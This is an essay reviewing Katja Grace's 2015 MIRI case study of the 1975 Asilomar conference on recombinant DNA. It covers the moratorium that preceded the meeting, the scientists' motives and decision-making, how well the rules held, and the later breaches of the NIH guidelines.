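# Katja Grace's 2015 Case Study of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA

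## The 1975 conference and how the report studied it

Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) is a 67-page case study of a meeting that biologists held in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. They met to decide whether to continue recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms in the laboratory, and with what precautions. Grace was then a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on keeping very capable AI systems from doing harm. MIRI released the study on 30 June 2015 as Technical report 2015–9, and Grace last revised it on 15 July.

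People sometimes cite the conference as an example of successful foresight, in which scientists saw the dangers of an emerging technology early and acted to reduce them. MIRI said in its announcement that it wanted to check whether this basic story is true and to find out what people preparing for AI and other unprecedented risks might learn from the events.

Grace's findings were mixed. The scientists were responding to fairly immediate dangers, which turned out to be almost nonexistent. Experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known that at the time. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general. It also plausibly prevented regulation and improved scientists' relationship with the public. Whether that was good for society depends on whether such research should go unregulated, a question Grace did not address.

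### From a cancelled experiment to the NIH guidelines

DNA is the molecule that carries an organism's genes, which are roughly its instructions for making proteins. Breeders had always altered organisms by crossing whole plants or animals. Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that the new idea was to cut out a chosen stretch of DNA, join it to DNA from something else, and put the result into a cell that would copy it. Biologists liked to use the bacterium *E. coli* as the host because it grows fast and tolerates a wide range of temperatures, but it also lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K12, which they believed could no longer survive outside the laboratory. Microbiologists worried that K12 might pick up a harmful gene and come into contact with related bacteria in someone's intestines.

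The safety concerns began with work in the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg's group studied SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells grown in a dish cancerous, and in 1972 they built a molecule that combined SV40 DNA with DNA from *E. coli*. The group planned to put such a molecule into living *E. coli*. Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, described the plan during a course where Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was teaching, and Pollack phoned Berg to tell him how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues, most of whom agreed with Pollack, and dropped the experiment.

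Grace's summary places Pollack's warning after the creation of the recombinant DNA molecule in 1972, but the warning probably came first. Mertz and Pollack spoke in the summer of 1971, according to *An Absolute Good?*, an article in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, and Peterson writes that Berg called off the work in early 1972. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement of the following years to experiments that Mertz and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, planned, carried out or abandoned.

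At that point few people could have made recombinant DNA, since Berg's method took many different enzymes and a good deal of skill. Then Mertz and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, found that EcoRI, an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, leaves "sticky ends" when it cuts DNA. EcoRI is a restriction enzyme, one of the proteins that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. It cuts the two strands at slightly different places, so each end has a short loose strand that can pair with any other end cut by EcoRI, whatever organism the DNA came from. Boyer, Morrow and Stanley Cohen of Stanford combined such techniques with plasmids, small pieces of DNA that float free inside bacteria and can carry a foreign gene into them. By the middle of 1973 they had *E. coli* copying frog DNA. Berg told Grace that the procedure had become simple enough for a high-school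 class.

Boyer reported on the enzyme in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting whose rules keep the proceedings private. A listener remarked, "now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The two chairs, Maxine Singer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, set aside half an hour the next morning to discuss hazards, but many participants had gone home by then. Those who remained voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences for a panel on the risks, and the journal *Science* printed it on 21 September. Accounts differ on how many of them wanted the letter made public. Singer, in a 1975 letter that Grace quotes, remembered "a substantial majority", while Peterson describes a slim majority.

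David Baltimore, then a virologist at MIT, later recalled in a talk at NIH that the academy was slow to respond (Baltimore 2022). Berg therefore called Baltimore and a few others and formed an ad hoc committee, which the academy later adopted as its own. The committee met for one day in April 1974 and sorted the worrying experiments into three types. It asked all scientists to hold off on two of them, those that put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacterial plasmids and those that used DNA from animal viruses. The third type inserted random pieces of animal DNA into bacteria and covered a far wider range of work. The committee could not agree to stop it, so it only urged caution.

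*Science* and *Nature* published this call for a moratorium in July 1974. The committee had no power to enforce it and no direct precedent for it. The nearest was a 1940 agreement among physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Others supported the moratorium anyway. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments, and a commercial supplier of restriction enzymes included a printed notice with a shipment to Singer's laboratory, saying it had sold the enzymes on the understanding that nobody would use them for such work.

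The committee had also asked for an international conference, which was held at Asilomar. Berg, Baltimore, Singer, Richard Roblin and the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner organised it. Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Many of the same people had attended a smaller meeting there in January 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses, which discussed recombinant DNA only briefly.

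Three working groups brought proposals on plasmids, animal viruses, and DNA from eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, from fungi to humans. The plasmid group's scheme had six classes. The lowest class covered experiments whose hazards scientists could assess and knew to be insignificant, because the organisms already swapped genes in nature. For the middle classes, nobody could fully predict the hazard, so the group considered how much the new DNA might change the host's ability to cause disease or to spread. Class VI covered experiments that the group thought nobody should do for now under any conditions.

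Each level of estimated risk then called for a matching level of precaution. Some precautions were physical containment, meaning equipment and working habits that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Brenner also pressed for biological containment, in which scientists would use weakened host organisms that were expected to die if they escaped. According to Berg, matching precautions to risk changed the course of the debate because participants no longer had to choose between banning everything and permitting everything. The conference ended the moratorium and recommended that most of the research go ahead under graded safeguards, with the most dangerous experiments still on hold.

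NIH took another sixteen months to turn the conference's recommendations into rules. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which NIH had set up to advise it, first met on 28 February 1975, within days of the conference. The RAC produced a draft that July, and forty-eight biologists signed a petition criticizing it as substantially weaker than what the scientific community had thought necessary. The RAC tried again, and after public hearings NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were a condition of NIH funding and did not bind private companies. By 2010 NIH had revised them nearly thirty times, mostly to make them more permissive, and Grace judged that by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

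### The project behind the study

MIRI studied the conference as part of a wider "investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems," as Grace described it in her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a historian of nuclear secrecy. She had been interviewing people for the investigation since at least April 2014. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a later page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, explains the reasoning most clearly. Critics had suggested that successful efforts against risk almost never combine certain features of AI safety work, such as a novel danger and a long wait before it arrives. Pessimism about AI safety is reasonable if people have often made such efforts and failed, but we can learn very little from the lack of successes if people have rarely tried. Finding out how often they have tried requires looking at cases.

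Grace's other long case study, published on 7 October 2015, was of the physicist Leó Szilárd. Its findings, as listed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), are as mixed as those on Asilomar. Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. He patented it in secret in 1934, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon. Grace could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither.

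Szilárd's campaign to persuade physicists to withhold sensitive results went better, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication set off nuclear weapons programmes in several countries. Szilárd's efforts could probably have been expected to slow the German project, but that project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons, so any delay may not have mattered much. He and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. A government committee on uranium followed, but it does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

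The Szilárd and Asilomar studies are useful to compare because the people in them were in such different positions. For years, Szilárd was nearly alone in worrying about a weapon that depended on physics nobody had yet discovered. The biologists of 1975 included some of the most eminent in their field, and they were worried about experiments they could have started almost immediately.

### Questions, sources and weak points

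Grace asked how similar the Asilomar conference was to current preparations for AI, how successful it was, and what else people working on present-day risks might learn from it. For the comparison with AI, she used six features that make AI safety work look unpromising, which she chose after talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. Taking the criteria from someone who doubted the work was sensible, because its supporters might have left out the features most awkward for them.

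In assessing the conference's success, Grace considered separately whether the predictions of danger were correct, whether they were reasonable on the evidence of the day, and whether the precautions would have worked had the danger been real. This separation is probably the best feature of the design, because the popular story treats these questions as one. In that story, the scientists took precautions and no disaster followed, so the precautions must have worked.

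Grace drew on four interviews and a large body of other material, including letters that Singer and Baltimore wrote in the 1970s, Singer's testimony to the California legislature, filmed recollections by several participants, and books and articles about the controversy. She quoted this material at length in 179 endnotes, which fill 35 pages, compared with 27 for the main text. The endnotes contain a good deal that the brisk main text leaves out.

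Only two of the four interviewees, Berg and Baltimore, took part in the conference. Berger spoke about AI safety and had no part in the history. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, had been in the field since around 1975 but did not attend. Berg and Baltimore both organised the conference, and their reputations depend to some extent on how people remember it. They were good witnesses to what the organisers intended, but they also had a personal interest in whether the conference was judged a success and whether the scientists' fears were judged reasonable.

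The interviewees were also recalling events from forty years earlier, which affects the case study's accuracy in places. Grace puts the tumour-virus meeting about a year and a half before the 1975 conference, based on her conversation with Berg, but the published proceedings that Peterson cites date it to 22–24 January 1973, just over two years before. Nothing in the case study depends on this date. A disagreement about the NIH guidelines matters more. Berg told Grace that the rules on general recombinant DNA work were gone, while Church told her that they were still in effect and that every such experiment needed the RAC's approval. Grace follows Berg in the main text and gives Church's statement only in an endnote, next to Berg's, without commenting on the conflict.

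Grace interviewed nobody who had opposed the conference or its recommendations. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium but then turned against the whole effort, and Cohen and Boyer came to detest the conference. Grace took all three men's views from recordings and other people's books. Boyer's and Cohen's complaints come largely from Henry Bourne's 2011 history of research at a San Francisco medical school. Most of the remaining criticism comes from *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), a history of the controversy by Sheldon Krimsky, who thought the organisers had made the agenda and the guest list too narrow.

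Grace could not put her own questions to the dissenters. She could ask Baltimore whether the safeguards would have worked against a real danger (he did not know), but not ask Cohen what he would have done instead. This gap is less damaging than it might have been, because Krimsky drew on interviews that MIT's oral history programme recorded in 1975, when the participants' memories were months old. For many purposes, those interviews are better evidence than anything Berg or Baltimore could say in 2015.

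The long endnotes partly make up for these gaps, since a reader can check Grace's sentences against her sources. For example, she writes that the moratorium delayed three types of experiment, but the passage from Krimsky in her notes gives two. An outside reviewer might have caught this, but MIRI said when it released the study that nobody had separately vetted the basic conclusions. It attached the same warning to the study of Szilárd. Grace described the wider lessons in Part III as "subjective judgments about complex situations based on scattered information," some her own and some those of more expert observers, and said she could not guarantee their accuracy or relevance.

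## What testimony and records show about why the scientists acted

### How the alarm travelled

Janet Mertz had doubts about genetic engineering before she met Robert Pollack. She thought of herself as a "middle-of-the-road radical" when she came to Berg's laboratory from MIT. When Berg suggested the SV40 project, she spent a long time wondering whether she wanted to help develop such techniques, but she took it on. At Cold Spring Harbor in 1971, Pollack asked her whether she had considered that the experiment would cross barriers that had stood since bacteria and people last shared an ancestor. He was also worried because SV40 causes cancer in hamsters.

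Mertz had decided to drop the work by the end of that week, according to her account in Krimsky's history, which Grace quotes. Even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of danger was too much for her, because she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people." Taken literally, those numbers imply 10⁻²⁴ expected deaths, too few to affect an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. Mertz was thinking about the atomic bomb and personal responsibility.

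She gave a different account in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast with recordings from the conference sessions. There she said that other people had halted a project she believed in, and that the decision was "above my pay grade." The earlier account is probably more reliable because she gave it within about a decade of the events, though even in that account she was upset at losing a good thesis topic.

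All the accounts agree that Pollack's call made Berg angry. In *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (2000), an oral history from interviews in 1997, Berg remembered thinking that the objection was "bunk". At 78 he told Discover magazine that he had told the caller to go to hell. It is less clear whether he knew Pollack at the time. Mertz recalls Berg asking who this kook was, while Berg recalled a good relationship that kept him from brushing Pollack off. The two men later organised the 1973 tumour-virus meeting together, so Berg may have been remembering their later friendship. Pollack was fourteen years younger and, according to the podcast, still a postdoctoral researcher, while Berg chaired his department.

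Berg then asked other scientists for advice. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics at Stanford, would not tell him to go ahead and said Berg would have to take responsibility for the consequences. Baltimore spent an evening with Berg at Cold Spring Harbor and advised against the experiment.

In 1997 Berg also claimed that the group had never planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. This is hard to believe, because Singer called the insertion the next logical step in the work in a 1975 letter, Mertz described it to Pollack's class, and Berg himself told Discover that the group had meant to put new genes into bacterial cells. Nobody tried it, so nobody knew that the hybrid would not have multiplied in *E. coli* anyway, because the group had cut the plasmid at a spot that destroyed its ability to replicate.

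Grace sees the exchange between Pollack and Berg as one of several signs that informal social mechanisms played "an overwhelming part" in producing the pause. Pollack had no official duty to look for hazards, and Berg had no obligation to listen. Two of the conference's working group leaders, Aaron Shatkin and Donald Brown, later gathered suggestions of possible dangers simply by writing to colleagues. By 1974 Berg was in Pollack's position himself. Scientists kept phoning him to ask for the plasmid that Cohen and Boyer had used, and when he asked what they wanted it for, they described what he called horror experiments, whose risks they had not considered.

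The finding is sound, but two details qualify it. Berg's pause is the best-known case of a scientist yielding to a colleague's objection, but he suspected that he would not have paused at all if David Jackson, the postdoctoral researcher who had built the hybrid molecule, had not been leaving for a job in Michigan. Informal pressure could also work against caution. In 1973 Cohen and Boyer drafted a sentence for their paper on frog DNA saying that scientists should carefully consider the potential hazards of such work, but they removed it after a reviewer called it "ridiculous".

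### A small risk that nobody could call zero

Berg told Grace that the members of the 1974 committee believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. People often adjust such memories after a danger fails to appear, but documents from the time largely match Berg's account. In its 1975 statement, the organising committee acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than scientists then suspected.

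The best evidence that the worry about health was sincere is probably the scientists' correspondence from September 1974 to February 1975, which Krimsky sorted into eight kinds of danger. They were answering colleagues' questions and had little reason to feign concern. One scientist hoped to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, so that hungry people could get more calories from plants. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, replied that such bacteria might deprive the gut of roughage and cause bowel disease, including cancer. Allan Campbell of Stanford considered what would happen if nitrogen-fixing genes got into the wrong species. He saw an extremely small chance of catastrophe, but that worried him more than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

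Laboratory workers were also being exposed to the viruses they studied. Biochemists who had moved into the field sucked virus solutions into pipettes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink. The 1973 tumour-virus meeting recommended regular blood tests for people who handled these viruses, and Berg recalled that almost everyone in his laboratory turned out to have antibodies to the virus they worked with. Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in people.

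Grace lists that meeting as one of the background conditions. Berg told her it had already raised concerns before the new methods made tumour-virus genes easy to manipulate. Much of the discussion in 1973 was about natural hybrids of SV40 and a common respiratory virus, which Andrew Lewis had found at NIH. Some of them could reproduce unaided, so they might have spread SV40 genes from person to person. When Lewis hesitated to share them, Watson threatened to complain to the director of NIH, to *Science* and to Congress unless he did. After the meeting, Watson was worried enough about viruses that cause leukaemia in cats to forbid their use at Cold Spring Harbor.

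### Vietnam, the bomb and *The Andromeda Strain*

Several of the scientists had been involved in the politics of the Vietnam War. Baltimore said that between 1968 and 1970 he had given up on larger causes, where he felt ineffective, and decided to focus his political efforts on the field he knew best. Berg had marched against the war. The atomic bomb was a more specific precedent. Baltimore had physicist friends at MIT who had worked on it and then campaigned for arms control. Before the conference, Maxine Singer's husband Daniel, a lawyer, sent Baltimore a copy of the letter in which Einstein and Szilárd had alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of such a bomb.

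Berg also met Leon Kass, a bioethicist, at a dinner at the Singers' house in the autumn of 1970. Kass followed up with a letter suggesting, among other things, that scientists write to a journal about the ethical problems. Berg was unpersuaded and thought many of the fears were "red herrings". Maxine Singer did almost exactly what Kass had proposed when she wrote to the academy and *Science* in 1973, but Grace could not tell whether Kass's letter had influenced her.

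Background like this can explain why people were receptive to an alarm. It explains less well why particular scientists raised one, since thousands of biologists lived through the same war and read about the same bomb without halting any research.

*The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a deadly microbe, is an even weaker explanation of the scientists' behaviour. The novel spent thirty weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list and was made into a film. Berg and Singer both said it fed public fears, and the *Boston Globe* mentioned it in a front-page headline the day after the conference. But this is evidence about the public, and none of the participants Grace quotes said the book had changed their own mind.

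### The lawyers' evening and the fear of outside control

On the last evening of the conference, three lawyers spoke: Daniel Singer, Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania and Roger Dworkin of Indiana University. Dworkin, who had heard about the meeting and written to Berg asking to speak, discussed what would happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA hurt somebody. In the recordings that Distillations obtained, he tells the audience that federal law requires employers to keep the workplace free from hazards, and points out that the statute does not contain the words "reasonably free". He also warns of multi-million-dollar lawsuits, which he says juries decide precisely because jurors are "experts in nothing."

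Dworkin later wrote that points any lawyer would have found elementary struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening." Berg called the session the turning point of the meeting. Krimsky, who disagreed with Berg about much else, concluded from interviews and that night's questions that personal liability was the social issue that worried the scientists most. The talk probably did matter, since Berg was an organiser and Krimsky a critic, and they agree to this extent.

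The organising committee already owed the academy a report, so it would have made recommendations of some kind even without Dworkin. He more likely made the audience more willing to accept them. The shock to the audience was partly planned. Capron told the podcast's producers that the Singers had taken him aside around dinner on the second day and asked the lawyers to shake things up, because the scientists were talking about their research and avoiding the question of safety. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist in the audience, was disturbed that people seemed more moved by the thought of paying damages than by the thought of giving somebody cancer.

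Fear of government control also pushed the scientists to act. Brenner repeatedly warned the participants that doing nothing would look self-serving and would bring legislation. Some of the plainest evidence is a letter that Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, wrote to a colleague in March 1976: "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Although she wrote it a year after the conference, the outcome was still open.

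Berg had another reason to want a visible result. A few weeks before the conference, he learned that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's cloning method, and he was furious. Almost nobody else at Asilomar knew. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, told Distillations that if a reporter had found out, the meeting would have looked like a way for scientists to get rich and would probably have collapsed.

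The testimony is not enough to determine how much of the caution was about health and how much was about autonomy, but the order of events helps. Berg dropped his experiment in 1971, when nobody was threatening him with legislation. John Barkstrom, in a 1985 law review article that Grace quotes, argued that a sincere interest in safety had slowly turned into a shield against regulation. That fits the dates better than the view that self-protection was the motive from the start.

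### What the organisers put in and left out

Berg and Baltimore credited several of their own choices with making the conference work, including the decision to admit journalists. They could ask questions and join the evening conversations, provided they published nothing until the meeting ended. Berg told Grace that the organisers had included journalists deliberately, so that the conference would not look like "a secretive meeting of scientists", but according to Cobb, the journalists asked to come. The reporters caused consternation among the scientists by switching on tape recorders at the first session. Brenner recalled being the only person to vote for making them turn the recorders off whenever the official one was off. He said everyone worried about seeming to cover something up because Watergate was so recent.

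The organizers also chose to discuss research alongside risk. Berg thought a meeting about hazards alone would have bored people or kept them away. Discussing both also helped with the safety problem, because Brenner's idea of a weakened host reached people who knew how to make one. Capron was less impressed. He noticed scientists queuing for the only payphone after each session to tell their laboratories what they had heard, and he asked from the platform why the meeting had spent so long on subjects "far removed from the immediate task at hand".

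The organisers' most disputed choice was which topics to exclude. Baltimore announced at the start that the conference would not discuss genetically engineering people or using the technique in weapons. Krimsky objected that the organisers had confined discussion to the hazards of experiments the participants wanted to do, which excluded commercial uses and deliberate misuse. The conference could therefore provide at most part of what a policy needed.

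Berg answered the criticism over the years by saying that the conference had only three days and that the other problems were still distant. Baltimore said the scientists felt unqualified to settle moral questions for everyone else. Both men thought an Asilomar-style meeting could not work for embryonic stem cell research, because people disagreed about it on religious grounds. Still, Berg told Discover that the criticism was legitimate. The plasmid working group did address weapons, calling for a treaty banning the military use of altered microbes. In May 1975 Baltimore wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the existing convention on biological weapons covered such microbes.

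These positions are compatible, because a narrow agenda can make agreement both easier to reach and less complete. Capron's objection is harder to answer, because it applies even to the agenda the organisers kept. He told the participants that they were "making ethical judgments" when they chose an acceptable level of risk, whether they liked it or not, and that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits on society's behalf.

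### Four weaknesses in the decision-making

Grace identified four features of the process that might have led to bad decisions if the danger had been real. The first was that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked on this tendency, and Berg's first response to Pollack was a good example of it. Pollack admitted that he would probably have found a way to stop worrying if his own work had depended on the technique, and described "a shade" that comes over people's eyes. This testimony is convincing because people were confessing to a fault in themselves or their friends. Grace considered whether everyone simply knew more about their own experiments and all the experiments were safe, but she thought discussion among experts should then have settled the matter quickly.

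Small groups also held control. The organising committee answered to the academy and had no duty to write what the participants wanted. The conference was itself a small group making decisions for everybody else. Krimsky noted that few participants came from the health sciences and that nobody represented environmental interests. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter comparing the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarette production. The guest list can be partly defended, because Richard Novick, who chaired the plasmid group, had looked for people who were worried about the consequences as well as expert in the field.

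Some of the scientists believed that nobody should ever restrict research. Richard Roblin remembered people opposing the 1974 moratorium for that reason alone, and Krimsky described a continuing tension at Asilomar between those who refused on principle to forbid any experiment and the majority, who would defer some. Grace considered the refusal dangerous because it would allow even plainly destructive experiments. Capron had argued against it on the last evening of the conference, telling the scientists that freedom of thought does not include freedom to injure other people.

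Finally, careers and autonomy were at stake, which affected what the organisers recommended. Baltimore explained that the 1974 committee was more lenient about experiments with random animal DNA partly for strategic reasons. The arguments against them were vaguer, and he feared that a strong position would make the whole statement harder to accept. Watson's change of mind may be another case. Berg suspected that Watson had worked out what secure laboratories would cost Cold Spring Harbor, though he granted that Watson may honestly have thought the first warning a mistake. Such guesses are weak evidence about either man's motives, since Berg had already built a secure laboratory and could equally be suspected of accepting the rules out of self-interest.

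### The vote on the last morning

The organisers wrote their recommendations overnight, and everyone had to leave the conference centre by noon on Thursday. They did not intend to hold a vote on the recommendations. One of them, whom Grace's notes do not name, later said this was "because we thought we would be voted down." Berg planned to present the document as the committee's own paper. Then Brenner, also an organiser, asked for a vote, and Berg agreed to a show of hands, starting with the first paragraph.

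The organisers won the votes easily. An observer quoted by Krimsky saw at most five or six hands raised against them at any point. Cohen voted against letting the organisers write up a "consensus" after the meeting, and remembered only Watson and Lederberg voting with him. The two counts may refer to different votes.

The show of hands may not have reflected full agreement. Cohen said that a "steam roller" had taken over and that people with contrary opinions were afraid to express them. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare". Henry Bourne, whose book reports both men's complaints, suggested that the apparent consensus was a product of fear. Ephraim Anderson, who had complained during the sessions that Berg was rushing people, said the participants voted yes partly to meet the deadline, without yet knowing the document's exact wording. Sinsheimer thought the final version differed in several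 important ways from the draft they had voted on.

Some scientists were also angry that dissent had not been published. Members of the plasmid group felt that the organisers had ignored their work and put the strictest limits on people who studied microorganisms. Novick asked the committee to publish the group's full report. The committee refused because the report might look like a minority report, and Baltimore had already warned that scientists would lose control of the issue if they could not agree.

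The lopsided vote does not refute Cohen, because people raising their hands in front of senior colleagues may have been afraid to dissent or wanted to catch a plane. But Cohen cannot know from his own memory what a hundred other people privately thought, and the rules would slow down his and Boyer's research. The recordings show that some people spoke up. Anderson protested about the pace, and Cohen himself compared the hope for safer host organisms to waiting for the Messiah. Younger scientists may have found it harder to object. But if most participants had secretly wanted looser rules, it would be odd that the organised protest later that year was a petition to NIH from forty-eight biologists for stricter ones.

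## What the conference did and did not achieve

### The disaster that never came

Experience since 1975 suggests that stricter rules would have had little danger to guard against. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that "literally millions" of experiments had been done over twenty years without incident, and that they knew of no documented hazard to public health. In 2004 Berg used almost the same sentence but changed the number to "hundreds of millions". Neither number looks like an actual count. Still, an epidemic could not have escaped notice, though mild infections among laboratory workers could have.

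The absence of accidents in the early years is weaker evidence of safety than their absence later, because scientists at first worked under the safeguards and put off the experiments that worried them most. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching some of them, yet the feared accidents still had not happened.

Biologists came to understand why the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared. Berg told Grace that cells and microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, so the laboratory mixtures were less strange than they had seemed. Church pointed out that for an accident to happen, someone would have to make a dangerous organism by mistake and let it escape, and it would then have to survive in the wild, where almost any change to an organism is a handicap. He thought such accidents were very unlikely but possible, and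 mentioned researchers who later altered an animal virus, expecting to make it milder, but made it more harmful.

This does not prove that the warnings of 1974 were mistaken. The scientists who gave them mostly thought disaster was improbable, and a large enough harm can justify precautions even at low odds. If one scientist had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, they would have expected a safe outcome with 99% and 99.99% probability, so the safe outcome is only weak evidence for one estimate over the other. What we have since learned about how microbes behave is much stronger evidence. Grace concluded that the worried scientists had predicted fairly well if they expected the precautions to prove unnecessary, though less well than colleagues who thought the risk even smaller.

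### Whether they should have known better

Berg told Grace that many of his colleagues now say "we should have known better". He thought they had overestimated the risks but had no data, so caution was sensible. He was already defending the decision on television in March 1977. The astronomer Martin Rees agreed that the moratorium soon looked too cautious but had not been unwise, while Watson thought it was a mistake.

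Grace noticed that these people may be answering different questions. One complaint is that the scientists reasoned badly from what they knew, and another is that they should have found out more. She doubted that present-day scientists are much better judges of the first complaint, since four decades of research have produced new discoveries but probably haven't improved general reasoning. She knew of no strong argument for safety that people should have seen in advance. Since most of the relevant scientists had thought the concern worth acting on, she tentatively supposed that they were right.

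However, Grace's endnotes contain a fairly good argument for safety. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg that new combinations of DNA arise constantly in nature, including in the human gut. Davis reasoned that if the laboratory combinations gave bacteria any advantage, such bacteria would already be widespread. He concluded that only laboratory workers were at risk, because they might catch an infection.

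Davis was largely right, but his colleagues could not be sure of it because nobody had yet established that natural exchange was so common. The inference that something cannot spread because it is not already widespread is also weak, since species carried to a new continent sometimes flourish there, a comparison Grace makes herself. Concern in 1974 was probably reasonable on this evidence.

The other complaint is stronger. Boyer recalled that "we all went in" knowing little about microbiology and infectious disease. Peterson likewise says many early researchers were slow to see the hazard because they had trained as biochemists. Some of the uncertainty came from the choice of participants, and the organisers could have reduced it by inviting more specialists in infection.

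### How well the moratorium held

The organisers achieved most of what they set out to do in the short run. The moratorium held, the conference reached enough agreement to end it, and the rules followed. Grace cautions that this success may be unsurprising, because she chose which actions to examine in hindsight, based on their importance.

Grace relies on Berg for the claim that scientists "universally" observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase but notes that many scientists protested. Robert Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission that was considering human cloning, is a more independent check. It reports no known violations. That is a safer claim than universal observance, because nobody was enforcing the moratorium and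 a quiet breach might have left no trace. But the field was small and competitive, and a published result from a forbidden experiment would have been hard to explain.

The claim should also be limited to the West. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques. Grace mentions this only in a note, as an example of deliberate danger, and gives no dates that would show whether the work took place during the moratorium. Josh Thorsteinson went further in an online forum comment, writing that the pause was effective in the West but did not stop the secret Soviet research. Either way, the Western scientists who kept to the voluntary seven-month halt published openly and cared about each other's opinion, which gave them a reason to comply that a secret military programme lacked.

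### The insulin gene at San Francisco

The best-known breach, two years later, was of the NIH guidelines. In January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, for carrying genes into bacteria, but scientists could not use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard the news third-hand by telephone at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Cook-Deegan, he apparently did not realise that approval and certification were different. He used the plasmid to clone the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene ever cloned, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it for rat growth hormone.

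Ullrich destroyed the insulin bacteria on 19 March, after his department's chairman spoke to the deputy director of NIH. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt, which became public when *Science* reported it in September.

In October 1977, the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported that the experiment had created no hazard. That seems right, since NIH certified pBR322 in July and the plasmid that replaced it was less safe. The newspaper also repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but this fits the dates less well. Cook-Deegan writes in one place that the group learned of the violation on 1 March, and in another that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on 4 February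 that the plasmid was uncertified. The group destroyed the material eighteen days after the first date and about six weeks after the second.

The university and NIH both investigated and took no further action. In 1995 a federal judge hearing a patent case questioned their findings, using facts that had not come out in either investigation. The university's appeal was pending when Cook-Deegan wrote. Nobody in the case disputed that the breach had begun by accident.

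He counts one other violation, which was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. This was a more serious breach of the rules on human subjects than of the NIH guidelines. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. A third case, that of Charles Thomas at Harvard, turned out to involve only missing paperwork. Thomas had helped write the guidelines and had followed them, though he thought the dangers were imaginary. NIH still froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it checked.

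Two known breaches are few for a competitive field, and neither caused an outbreak. But the San Francisco case shows a weakness of self-regulation, because the researchers had a strong reason to keep an embarrassing mistake quiet. It took a reporter to make the mistake public and a lawsuit to test the official account. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, told The Harvard Crimson that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended "totally" on the scientists' regulating themselves.

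### Grants, neighbours and the decline of the rules

The guidelines were legally weak because they were not regulations and NIH could enforce them only through its contracts with the institutions it funded. This still gave NIH a great deal of power because, according to Baltimore, it supplied more than 90% of the research money. Two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also told their grantees to comply.

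Scientists had observed the moratorium without any such pressure, so Grace did not attribute all compliance to money. But the moratorium covered a short list of experiments and scientists expected it to end soon, whereas the guidelines covered most of the field for years. Cook-Deegan compared the first to driving a few laps "under the caution flag" and the second to fitting a permanent speed limiter. He thought heavier or less flexible rules would probably have led to more breaches.

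Companies did not depend on NIH, and many people expected them to ignore the guidelines. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every RAC recommendation, and Berg said that companies conformed better than almost any university. Berg attributed this to their plants being in the middle of communities. If the neighbours had learned that a company was breaking the rules, they might have picketed it and shut it down, so it was cheaper to build very secure laboratories, which universities had less money to do.

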